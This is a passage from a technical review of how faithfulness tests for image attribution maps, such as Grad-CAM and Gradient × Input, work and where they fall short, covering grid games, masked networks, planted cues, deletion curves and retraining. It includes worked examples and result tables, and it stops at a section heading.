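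The averaging considerably raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation. This supports the view that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The Efficient version randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. Instead, it sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

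ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low if most scores fall into one bin and high if they are spread evenly. The result of the test is

q = [ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)] / ξ(trained network).

Hedström and colleagues expect a positive result for a faithful method, because a random network's map should contain less information and look more disordered.

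CGI would probably do badly on the Efficient test for the same reason that it does well on the original test. If a random network's map keeps 0.2% of its scores, the other 99.8% are zeros in a single bin, so the entropy is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 bins, the trained network's map keeps 10% of its scores, and the nonzero scores in both maps are spread evenly over the other bins. The entropy is then about 0.02 for the random network and 0.78 for the trained one, which gives a result of −0.97, close to the minimum of −1. A blank map seems reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, so this result would reflect the assumption behind the Efficient test more than a fault in CGI.

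Researchers still use several versions of the randomisation test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the Efficient version for satellite and aerial images, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the test and its variants as a measure of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of a network's layers in three ways and found mostly low rank correlations between the maps. But shuffling the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. This might mean that the maps were insensitive to that layer or that shuffling it hardly affected the network's output, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

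*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original cascade and measures the absolute rank correlation between the maps. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test does not establish this, because maps of pure noise would also have low similarity.

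## Tests in which the regions that can matter are known

Randomising a network's weights can show that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map marks the right part of the photograph. To test that, researchers need images in which they know where the evidence lies. Some assemble such images from ordinary photographs, while others plant the evidence before they train the network.

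### The grid pointing game

Suppose an experimenter arranges photographs of a boat, a dog, a teapot and a lorry in a 2 × 2 grid and computes an attribution map for "boat". The grid pointing game scores this map by the share of positive attribution in the boat's cell:

L = (positive score in the boat's cell) / (positive score in the whole grid)

If the boat's cell has a positive total of 6 and the other three cells have 2, 1 and 1, the result is 0.6. A map with the same positive score everywhere gets 0.25.

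Rao and colleagues played this game with VGG19 and ResNet152. They used only ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, because a photograph confidently classified as a dog should contain little evidence for a boat. They built 500 grids and computed a map for each of the four classes in every grid, which gave 2,000 maps per method.

The other photographs in the grid can still influence the "boat" logit. A grid measures 448 × 448 pixels, four times the network's usual input area, so the network applies its classifier at every position of the enlarged feature maps and averages the results. In VGG, each photograph fills 7 × 7 cells after the last pooling layer, and the classifier covers a window of that size. The window therefore has (7 + 1)² = 64 possible positions, and only four of them lie entirely within one photograph.

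Similar classes make this worse. One grid had two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and when the researchers covered patches of the grid, the logit of one breed responded to both dogs. An accurate map would mark both dogs and lose points for doing so. Rao and colleagues found that in many apparent failures, the map marked features that the network might have used. The game cannot distinguish these cases from errors of the attribution method.

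### Separate classification heads

They therefore designed DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, a copy of the layers that turn feature maps into logits. The head for the top left photograph receives no input from the other three, so any nonzero score for them in that head's map is wrong.

DiFull also places photographs of the same class, such as boats, in the top left and bottom right corners, but each head can use only the photograph in its own corner. A method that marks boats wherever they appear will mark both, while a faithful method will mark only the one the head can use. The researchers built 1,000 such grids and computed maps for these two corners, again giving 2,000 maps per method.

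DiPart is a less strict version of DiFull. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, but each head uses only the feature-map cells that correspond to its own photograph. Those cells depend on pixels slightly beyond the photograph's border, so neighbouring photographs still have some influence on the head's output. The results were close to DiFull's.

These tests don't measure where a map puts its score within the correct cell. A map that puts all its score on the empty sky above the boat still gets a perfect 1. Rao and colleagues therefore treat DiFull as a coarse check. A faithful method must pass it, but passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

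### Comparing the methods at the same layer

Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM normally explain different amounts of the network, so Rao and colleagues applied both at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer. They enlarged the coarser maps to the size of the grid before scoring them.

They present the scores as box plots and describe the pattern in words:

| Test and layer | Gradient × Input | Grad-CAM |
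|---|---|---|
| Grid game, input | Close to chance | Very poor; median below chance on VGG19 |
| Grid game, middle | Poor | Poor |
| Grid game, final | Very good | Very good |
| DiFull, input | Near perfect | Very poor |
| DiFull, middle | Near perfect | Poor |
| DiFull, final | Near perfect | Worse than in the grid game |

The methods' usual reputations come from comparing the first row for Gradient × Input with the third row for Grad-CAM. At the final layer, the two methods perform almost equally in the grid game. The pattern was similar in five other networks. It also appeared with VGG11 and ResNet18 in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022).

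For ResNet152, this agreement is expected because the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so the two methods have the same positive scores at the final layer. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used maps from both methods to train ResNet-50 networks and got very similar results at the final layer. It attributes the remaining differences to randomness in training.

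This equality does not hold in DiFull, because a disconnected cell has a derivative of zero. Suppose one feature map responds to hulls and has an activation of 4 in both boat cells and 0 in the other two. The logit of the top left head has a derivative of 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each activation by the derivative in the same cell gives (4, 0, 0, 0), which scores 1. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 1/4 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. This gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which scores 0.5 because half of the attribution falls on the boat in a cell that is not connected to the head.

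The same reasoning explains the other near-perfect results. Layer-CAM, which uses local derivatives, passed DiFull, whereas Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class. Gradient × Input had small errors at later layers because enlarging the maps spread some of the score across the borders.

Gradient × Input's success in DiFull is weaker evidence than its failure in the ordinary grid game. Any method that multiplies by the local derivative must give zero to pixels that cannot affect the logit, however noisy its scores are elsewhere. The grid game is a harder test because the method must find the boat among pixels that are all connected to the output. At the input, Gradient × Input barely did better than guessing.

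Layer-wise relevance propagation localised well in the grid game, even at the input, but only with rules that favoured positive contributions as they passed the model's score backwards. With the ε-rule, which matches Gradient × Input in ReLU networks when ε is negligible, it localised poorly at the input.

A rule that does well in the grid game can still assign score to regions the network cannot use. Rao and colleagues showed this by adding a layer to a DiFull network. One new unit summed the activations from the disconnected cells, and another produced the negative of that sum. The two cancelled in the next layer, so the outputs stayed the same. But a rule that followed only positive contributions now assigned nearly all the score to the disconnected cells.

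More recent papers still use the game. *How to Probe* (2025) uses 500 grids of 3 × 3 photographs, where chance is 1/9. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a certified score, which measures how well localisation holds up when the input contains noise. On ResNet18, the best method still depended on the layer, with layer-wise relevance propagation scoring highest at the input and Grad-CAM at the final layer, on both the ordinary and the certified score.

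### Smoothing the pixel scores

Gradient × Input scores can contain information about position even when they localise poorly at the input. The grid game counts only positive scores, before nearby positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell score 5, −3, 4 and −2, and those in a wrong cell score 5, −5, 4 and −4. Both cells have a positive total of 9, so neither stands out. If we add up all the scores in each cell first, the correct cell has 4 and the wrong one has 0.

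Rao and colleagues achieved a similar effect by blurring the maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its surroundings. On VGG19, this greatly improved the localisation of both Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer in the grid game. In one picture of a dog and a wolf, the raw Gradient × Input map for the dog had scores around both animals, but after blurring, only the scores on the dog were positive.

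A blurring kernel of 257 pixels is wider than one photograph in the grid, so it spread some score into neighbouring cells and slightly lowered the DiFull results. The blurred map is also about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map and loses the fine detail that a pixel-level method is supposed to offer.

The researchers also checked whether the blurred maps did well on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of maps at the input and those of Grad-CAM at the final layer:

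| Kernel width in pixels | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient × Input, VGG19 | Gradient × Input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Integrated gradients came close to Grad-CAM on VGG19, but Gradient × Input had only a moderate correlation there and almost none on ResNet152. Blurring did not improve Gradient × Input's localisation on ResNets.

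Rao and colleagues suspected that blurring did not help on ResNets because of batch normalisation, which the standard VGG19 lacks. Batch normalisation centres the values entering the next layer around zero, so their signs no longer indicate whether a feature is present, and much of the evidence moves into the biases. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped. This fits the mathematics of completeness, since Gradient × Input leaves out the bias terms and blurring cannot restore them.

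### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

DiFull changes how the network processes a grid. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, instead trained a network that could not use the bottom of any image. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG16 and fixed at zero all weights connecting the lower nine of the fourteen rows of the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer. The top five rows still depended on pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, had no influence on the output.

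The network remained a reasonable classifier, with a correct top prediction for 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, one from photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part.

For each map, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values in the invisible part by the same quantity for the whole map. A map with equal values everywhere would score √(54/224) = 0.49, and a faithful map would score 0. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on the assembled images and 0.22 on the generated ones. Its maps were therefore concentrated in the visible part but still marked animals that could not have affected the prediction.

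Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which measure the weights instead of deriving them from gradients, did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, with 0.20 and 0.21 on the assembled images. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM, with 0.29. HiResCAM had exactly 0 on both sets, because the derivatives in the masked rows are zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise before any training. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, with random weights, in which the linear layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If the layer has V filters and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

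[(V − 20)/√V] · √(h′w′/(16π)) · [τ²/(hw)] · ‖m‖.

Here the feature maps measure h × w cells before pooling and h′ × w′ after, τ² is the variance of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the Euclidean norm of the pixels under the cell's filter window. The bound is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including the half that the network ignores. Grad-CAM's weights come from the visible half but multiply the feature maps everywhere. The weighted sum at an ignored cell is as likely to be positive as negative, and the final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive.

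The masked network is an extreme case, but a milder form of this error is possible in VGG without any mask. The error cannot occur at the final layer of an ordinary ResNet, because Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing there.

HiResCAM can also misplace evidence, despite its perfect score. Its map is zero over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% has no influence on the prediction. The fifth row of feature-map cells is centred 72 pixels from the top, and its cells depend on pixels up to 98 rows below that centre, as far as row 170. Evidence in rows 89 to 170 can therefore change the prediction, but HiResCAM assigns it to cells higher up. Any map from a late layer can misplace evidence in this way, even when it describes the later layers exactly.

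### Planted evidence

People often use attribution maps to find out whether a classifier relies on an accidental cue, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Researchers can test how well the maps do this by planting a cue, but they must make sure that the network uses it.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks on a dataset built to control which features should matter more, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that a network need not use a cue just because it correlates with the label. A network that can recognise the background perfectly may ignore an object that always appears with it, and a map that leaves out the object would then be correct.

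They solved this by making the original evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random. Then they altered every photograph with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. Because the species is unrelated to the label, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%, and one that reaches 95% must be using the altered region.

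They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the region F where an alteration could appear:

share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over F / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

The share should be close to 100%, and a random map's share would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers. None of the five methods tested came consistently close to 100%. They included Grad-CAM and the plain gradient but not Gradient × Input. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image.

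Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of its shortfall, because even a correct map would place some of its score outside a small watermark.

But resolution doesn't explain all the findings. The maps often marked a watermark when it was present but not the place where it was missing, although a network can use the watermark's absence as evidence for the negative class. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the alteration, the share inside the region hardly rose for most combinations of method and alteration. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for an unknown cue, because a map that shows mostly the bird would give false reassurance.

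Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a classifier that must use a known cue, and check whether their chosen method finds it, before analysing the real classifier. Success would be evidence mainly about similar cues, since the results differed greatly between watermarks and other alterations.

Security research offers another kind of planted cue, the trigger of a trojan. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker implants in a network, usually by tampering with the training data, so that a certain trigger in the image produces an output the attacker chose. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests attribution methods by whether they help rediscover such triggers. It notes that in earlier evaluations these methods often struggled to beat trivial baselines. Comparing against a baseline is useful because a localisation score means little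 until we know what a map made without the network would score.

### Birds assembled from parts

Planted cues test whether a map highlights one decisive region, but ordinary objects have several parts that matter to different degrees. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of these parts. Researchers can render an image again without one part and measure how much the logit falls to estimate that part's true importance.

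The researchers also removed random bird parts from half of the training images so that incomplete birds would not be new to the networks. They trained the networks to accept every species compatible with the remaining parts.

They added up the attribution scores within each part and compared the totals with the measured importance. Gradient × Input explained the network from the pixels up, and Grad-CAM was in its usual form. All scores run from 0 to 1, with higher values better:

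| Measure | Gradient × Input, VGG16 | Grad-CAM, VGG16 | Gradient × Input, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a sufficient set of parts | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Leaves unimportant parts and background objects unmarked | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Ranks parts by importance | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Overall score | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The overall score also includes other measures. On VGG16, Grad-CAM's lead is much larger than the variation between training runs, since the overall score of Gradient × Input changed by only 0.023 when the researchers retrained the network.

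The ranking scores look better than they are because they convert a rank correlation ρ into (1 + ρ)/2, so a score of 0.5 means no relation. On VGG16, the average ρ with measured importance was 0.10 for Gradient × Input and 0.50 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the averages were 0.08 and 0.10, so Grad-CAM's advantage almost vanished and neither map was a good guide to which part mattered most.

Pixel-level noise alone probably doesn't explain why Gradient × Input ranks the parts poorly, because adding up the scores within a part lets positive and negative values cancel, much as blurring does. Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods they examined were weak at this task. They suggest that one number per region may be too simple a description of the network, because the importance of a beak can depend on which other parts are visible.

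Tests on artificial images also provide only limited evidence about how a method performs on photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023), another benchmark of this kind, says that its fully synthetic networks and data may seem primitive but are useful as a laboratory because researchers know the correct answer. Failure there reveals a fault in the method, but a method that passes may still fail on photographs.

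### Expected results for CGI

Rao and colleagues did not test CGI, and the experiments with masked networks, altered bird photographs and artificial birds did not include it. Its likely results can only be inferred from its definition and the results for Gradient × Input.

CGI would almost certainly leave the disconnected cells of DiFull blank, as well as the bottom of the images in the masked VGG16. A pixel that cannot affect a logit has a derivative of zero, and competition can't turn a zero into a positive score. CGI would avoid Grad-CAM's errors there, but Gradient × Input already avoids them without competition.

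The grid game is harder to predict. Let L be the localisation score of the Gradient × Input map, a the share of positive score that survives competition inside the correct cell, and b the share that survives outside it. CGI's localisation score would be

aL / [aL + b(1 − L)].

If L is at the chance level of 0.25, a is 10% and b is 2%, the result is 0.63. If a and b are equal, the result stays at 0.25. There is some reason to expect a to be larger than b, because "dog" should win more pixels than "boat" in the dog's cell. But input gradients are so noisy that one of the other 996 classes may win many of the pixels, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

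Blurring might not improve a CGI map the way it improved Gradient × Input on VGG19. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the dog's cell score 5 and −5 for "boat", and the second pixel scores −6 for some other class. Competition keeps the 5 and deletes the −5, so the two can no longer cancel when the map is blurred. Blurring every class's map before applying competition would avoid this but produce a coarser map.

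With only two classes, as in the altered bird photographs, competition may have no effect. A two-class network can learn logits that are nearly negatives of each other, so that each pixel that scores positively for one class scores negatively for the other. CGI would then keep every score and produce the same map as Gradient × Input.

On the artificial birds, CGI could make the opposite error and leave the beak blank in the map of the correct species even though the network relied on it. The 50 species have only four types of beak, so on average about a dozen share each type. If removing the beak lowers the logits of all the species that share it, the beak matters to each of them, but at any one pixel CGI keeps a positive attribution only for the species whose attribution is highest there.

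## Tests that delete or keep the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion tests need no planted evidence, so researchers can run them on ordinary photographs.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts with the whole photograph and replaces its pixels with grey, from the highest attribution score to the lowest. An insertion test starts with a grey image and restores the pixels in the same order. The experimenter plots the class probability after each step, and the area under the curve is the test score. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes these curves as the standard benchmarks for attribution maps.

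Suppose a photograph has four equal parts, and a map ranks them in the order hull, sail, sea, sky. The probability of "boat" might change like this:

| Parts deleted or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The areas are 0.25 for deletion and 0.66 for insertion. A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.66 for deletion and 0.25 for insertion, because restoring parts in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. A random ranking should therefore get about the same score on both tests, as long as both use the same grey.

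### What the grey pixels do

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the replacement itself lowers accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

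A deletion curve can therefore fall steeply because the grey pixels disrupt the network rather than because they cover the evidence. This is a particular concern for Gradient × Input, because its scores estimate how far the logit falls when a pixel is set to zero. The highest-scoring pixels may be the ones whose removal disrupts the network most, whether or not they show the boat.

The shape of the grey area can also carry information. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) searched for masks that would make a network predict the wrong class. One photograph showed a bird, and the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. With a mask made for "frog", the insertion score for that class was 0.71, even though every visible pixel came from the bird photograph. An insertion curve alone therefore can't establish that the visible pixels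 caused the network's original answer.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the first problem with ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. They ranked the pixels of every training and test photograph with the attribution method, replaced between 10% and 90% of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. The better the method identifies informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be.

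With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 66.75% when the pixels were chosen by the plain gradient, 68.20% by integrated gradients and 70.38% by guided backpropagation. Accuracy was lower when the pixels were chosen at random (63.53%) or by an edge detector (65.94%). It fell to 11.09% with a method that squares the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the photograph and averages them. Hooker and colleagues did not test Gradient × Input or Grad-CAM.

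Grad-CAM did well when other researchers applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), it clearly outperformed most other methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it slightly outperformed the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, and when they smoothed their own maps, their results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

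Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion on three image collections, with maps that included squared versions of both Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions. For Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, the effect of blurring was inconclusive.

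They also compared two ways of removing pixels without using the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, a network retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random reached 62.0% accuracy. When a single random rectangle covered the same area, accuracy was 5.3%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can make up for scattered gaps but not for a missing block. Grad-CAM's good ROAR results may therefore come partly from the shape of its maps. CGI's results would look worse if its surviving pixels are scattered, because their neighbours would still show much of what the test removed.

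ROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. For example, the imagined network described earlier recognises boats by the water. If a map correctly marks the water, ROAR covers it in every photograph, and the new network can learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly.

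An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR has the same weakness. Their data had 16 features, all containing noise from a shared source, but only four contained the signal. They considered a ranking that put the other 12 first to be the worst possible. Deleting those 12 quickly ruined the original linear model but did no harm after retraining, which they took as evidence for retraining. However, the original model used the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so a faithful map of that model would have to give them some credit.

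Retraining can make the mask-shape problem worse, because the new network can learn to predict the class from the shape of the mask. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, altered 70% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. In one version they altered a circle in the centre, and in the other the centre and a small region at the edge that depended on the class. The retrained networks reached 66% accuracy on the first version and 88% on the second, although both versions had lost the central part of the image, where the object usually is.

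### Fine-tuning the network for deletions

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both problems by fine-tuning the network once on ImageNet, before they test any map. They divide each image into 16 patches and, in half of the training images, set one random patch to zero. Images with a missing patch then resemble the network's training data. The position of the missing patch can't reveal the class, because it doesn't depend on the image.

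The test deletes each patch in turn and records how far the logit falls. It then computes the rank correlation between these falls and the sum of the map's scores in each patch. A correlation of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the logit falls, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

Fine-tuning seems to change the network only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned versions, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

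Hesse and colleagues also ran two tests on the original ResNet-50, one that deletes single patches and one that deletes more and more of the image. Higher is better in all three:

| Test | Gradient × Input | Gradient × Input, absolute scores | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion, original network | 0.124 | 0.242 | 0.537 |
| Single patches, original network | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.342 |
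| Single patches, fine-tuned network | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.236 |

Grad-CAM leads in every row, but its single-patch score fell by almost a third after fine-tuning, while that of Gradient × Input hardly changed. Some of Grad-CAM's lead on the original network therefore appears to come from the images being unfamiliar to that network. After fine-tuning, a version of integrated gradients scored 0.255, narrowly above Grad-CAM's 0.236, and both are weak correlations. BagNet-33, a network that judges small patches separately and adds up the evidence, reached 0.797 with its built-in maps.

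XGrad-CAM had exactly the same results as Grad-CAM in all three tests, as expected for ResNet-50, where averaging the gradients changes nothing. So the gap between Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM must come from the layer where each multiplies gradients by values, or from Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

When Hesse and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the network, every method they examined scored better on the fine-tuned test. Removing the remaining biases improved almost all of the scores further. This agrees with the theory that one fault of Gradient × Input is that it leaves out the bias terms.

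Recomputing the map after every step of progressive deletion made Gradient × Input do much better. It then gave the best results, along with two versions of integrated gradients. The map describes how the network responds near one image, so it becomes outdated once much of that image is gone. The method's low score in the first row of the table shows that the original map predicts the effects of large deletions poorly, but not that it is equally wrong about small changes.

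The single-patch test has limits too. If a photograph contains two boats and either is enough for the network, deleting one patch may hardly change the logit, and a map that marks both boats will look wrong. The test is also coarse. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods' results were between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish well.

### Justifying the right label and no other

The masks that turned a bird into a "frog" suggest another way to test a method, which is to use it to make maps for classes that the network rejects. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues treat a map as a proof that the network assigns a label, and borrow two terms from logic. A method is complete if it can justify the labels the network assigns, and sound if it cannot justify any others. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether a map's scores add up to the logit.

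Let f(a) be the network's probability for label a on the whole photograph, and g(a) the insertion score of the method's map for that label. Then

completeness(a) = min{max(g(a), 0.01) / f(a), 1}

soundness(a) = min{max(f(a), 0.001) / g(a), 1}.

The small constants keep labels with tiny probabilities from dominating the results. For each photograph, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest value over all labels, then average over the photographs.

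In one of their examples, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One method's maps for these labels had insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29. Both scores are above the network's own probabilities, so completeness is 1 for both labels. But the score for "desktop computer" was more than twice the network's probability for the whole photograph, and that map's soundness was only about 0.44. An ordinary insertion test would have scored only the map for "desk" and missed this.

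They tested several methods with a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They then repeated the test on crops from the corners of the photographs. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for the other measures:

| Images and map | Deletion | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Gradient × Input | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
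| Original, random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Original, centred blob | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Original, optimised mask | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Corners, Gradient × Input | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Corners, random | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Corners, centred blob | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Corners, optimised mask | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The optimised mask is the paper's own method. It searches for a small region that keeps the label's probability high when pixels from another photograph replace the rest of the image. The comparison included neither CGI nor Grad-CAM, although Gupta and Arora, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed CGI three years earlier.

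On the original images, Gradient × Input beats a random map on all four measures, but only narrowly on deletion. On the corner crops, it is far better than random on deletion but no better on insertion. The network seems to need the method's top pixels to recognise the object, but those pixels alone aren't enough. The pattern reversed on CIFAR-10 with a different network, where Gradient × Input was well ahead of random on insertion (0.51 against 0.26) but behind it on deletion (0.32 against 0.26).

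The centred blob is the same for every photograph and uses no information from the network, yet it does better than Gradient × Input on insertion and completeness. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the data, since the object is usually in the middle of the picture. The results on corner crops partly support this explanation. The blob's lead over random in completeness shrinks from 0.26 to 0.14, but its lead in insertion hardly changes, from 0.29 to 0.27. This may be because large objects still reach the middle of a corner crop, or because the network recognises more in one continuous region than in scattered pixels.

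A method can also get a good soundness score without distinguishing between classes. One method in the comparison returned the same map for every label and scored 0.84, because a map of the correct object rarely justifies a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return the same map for every label, its soundness rose considerably. Gradient × Input maps can also look very similar for different classes, as they did for the handwritten 3, so the method's soundness score of 0.80 is weak evidence that it tells classes apart.

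It is hard to predict how CGI would do. Competition might lower its completeness by removing evidence that the correct class shares with others. It could also lower soundness, because a CGI map for "frog" keeps the pixels of a bird photograph that favour "frog" over every other class, and those might be just the pixels that make the network predict "frog". The result would also depend on how the software orders pixels with equal scores, since insertion needs a complete ranking and most scores in a CGI map may be zero. Gupta and colleagues noticed odd horizontal lines in some of their masked images where many pixels had the same score.

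Li and colleagues define soundness and completeness differently from Gupta and colleagues, who compare maps across labels. The measures from Li and colleagues apply to the map of a single class and resemble precision and recall. A map is sound if the pixels it marks are predictive, and complete if it marks all the predictive pixels. A map that marks only the tip of a mast could be sound, if the tip is predictive, but it would be far from complete. By this standard, CGI probably gives up some completeness because it leaves out shared evidence.

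Li and colleagues also use the size of the scores. Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only the order of the scores, so a map that gives the hull 10 and the sail 9 gets the same result as one that gives them 10 and 1.

### When the tests disagree

These tests often rank attribution methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that the best method by one measure is often the worst by another. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient localised about as well as chance at the final layer, but deleting the pixels they highlighted sharply reduced the model's confidence.

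Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested how consistent such measures are. They used mosaics of four photographs instead of deletion, and compared methods that included Grad-CAM but not Gradient × Input. They ranked the methods on each mosaic and calculated how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the measure was the share of positive score on the correct photographs, agreement on ResNet-50 was 0.88 for cats and sports cars and 0.71 across ImageNet. On VGG11 it stayed below 0.6.

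A single measure can therefore rank methods fairly consistently from one image to the next. But Fresz and colleagues found that different measures usually produced different rankings, and no method did well on all of them. They judged this by eye and did not calculate how closely the measures agreed. Consistency also doesn't make a measure valid, since a measure that always ranked smooth maps highest would be very consistent.

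*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that, without known correct attributions, most measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors, so the choice of competitors and controls matters. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, against 0.211 and 0.605 for a random control. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies crop diseases, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 for a random order.

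Both papers treat a better score than the random control's as evidence that the map shows what the network relies on. But a random order scatters pixels across the image, while Grad-CAM's order reveals or covers whole regions. The experiments with random rectangles and centred blobs suggest that this difference alone can change the result. A fairer control would be a map as smooth as Grad-CAM's but unrelated to the photograph, such as the Grad-CAM map of a different image.

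## Explaining one class against the others

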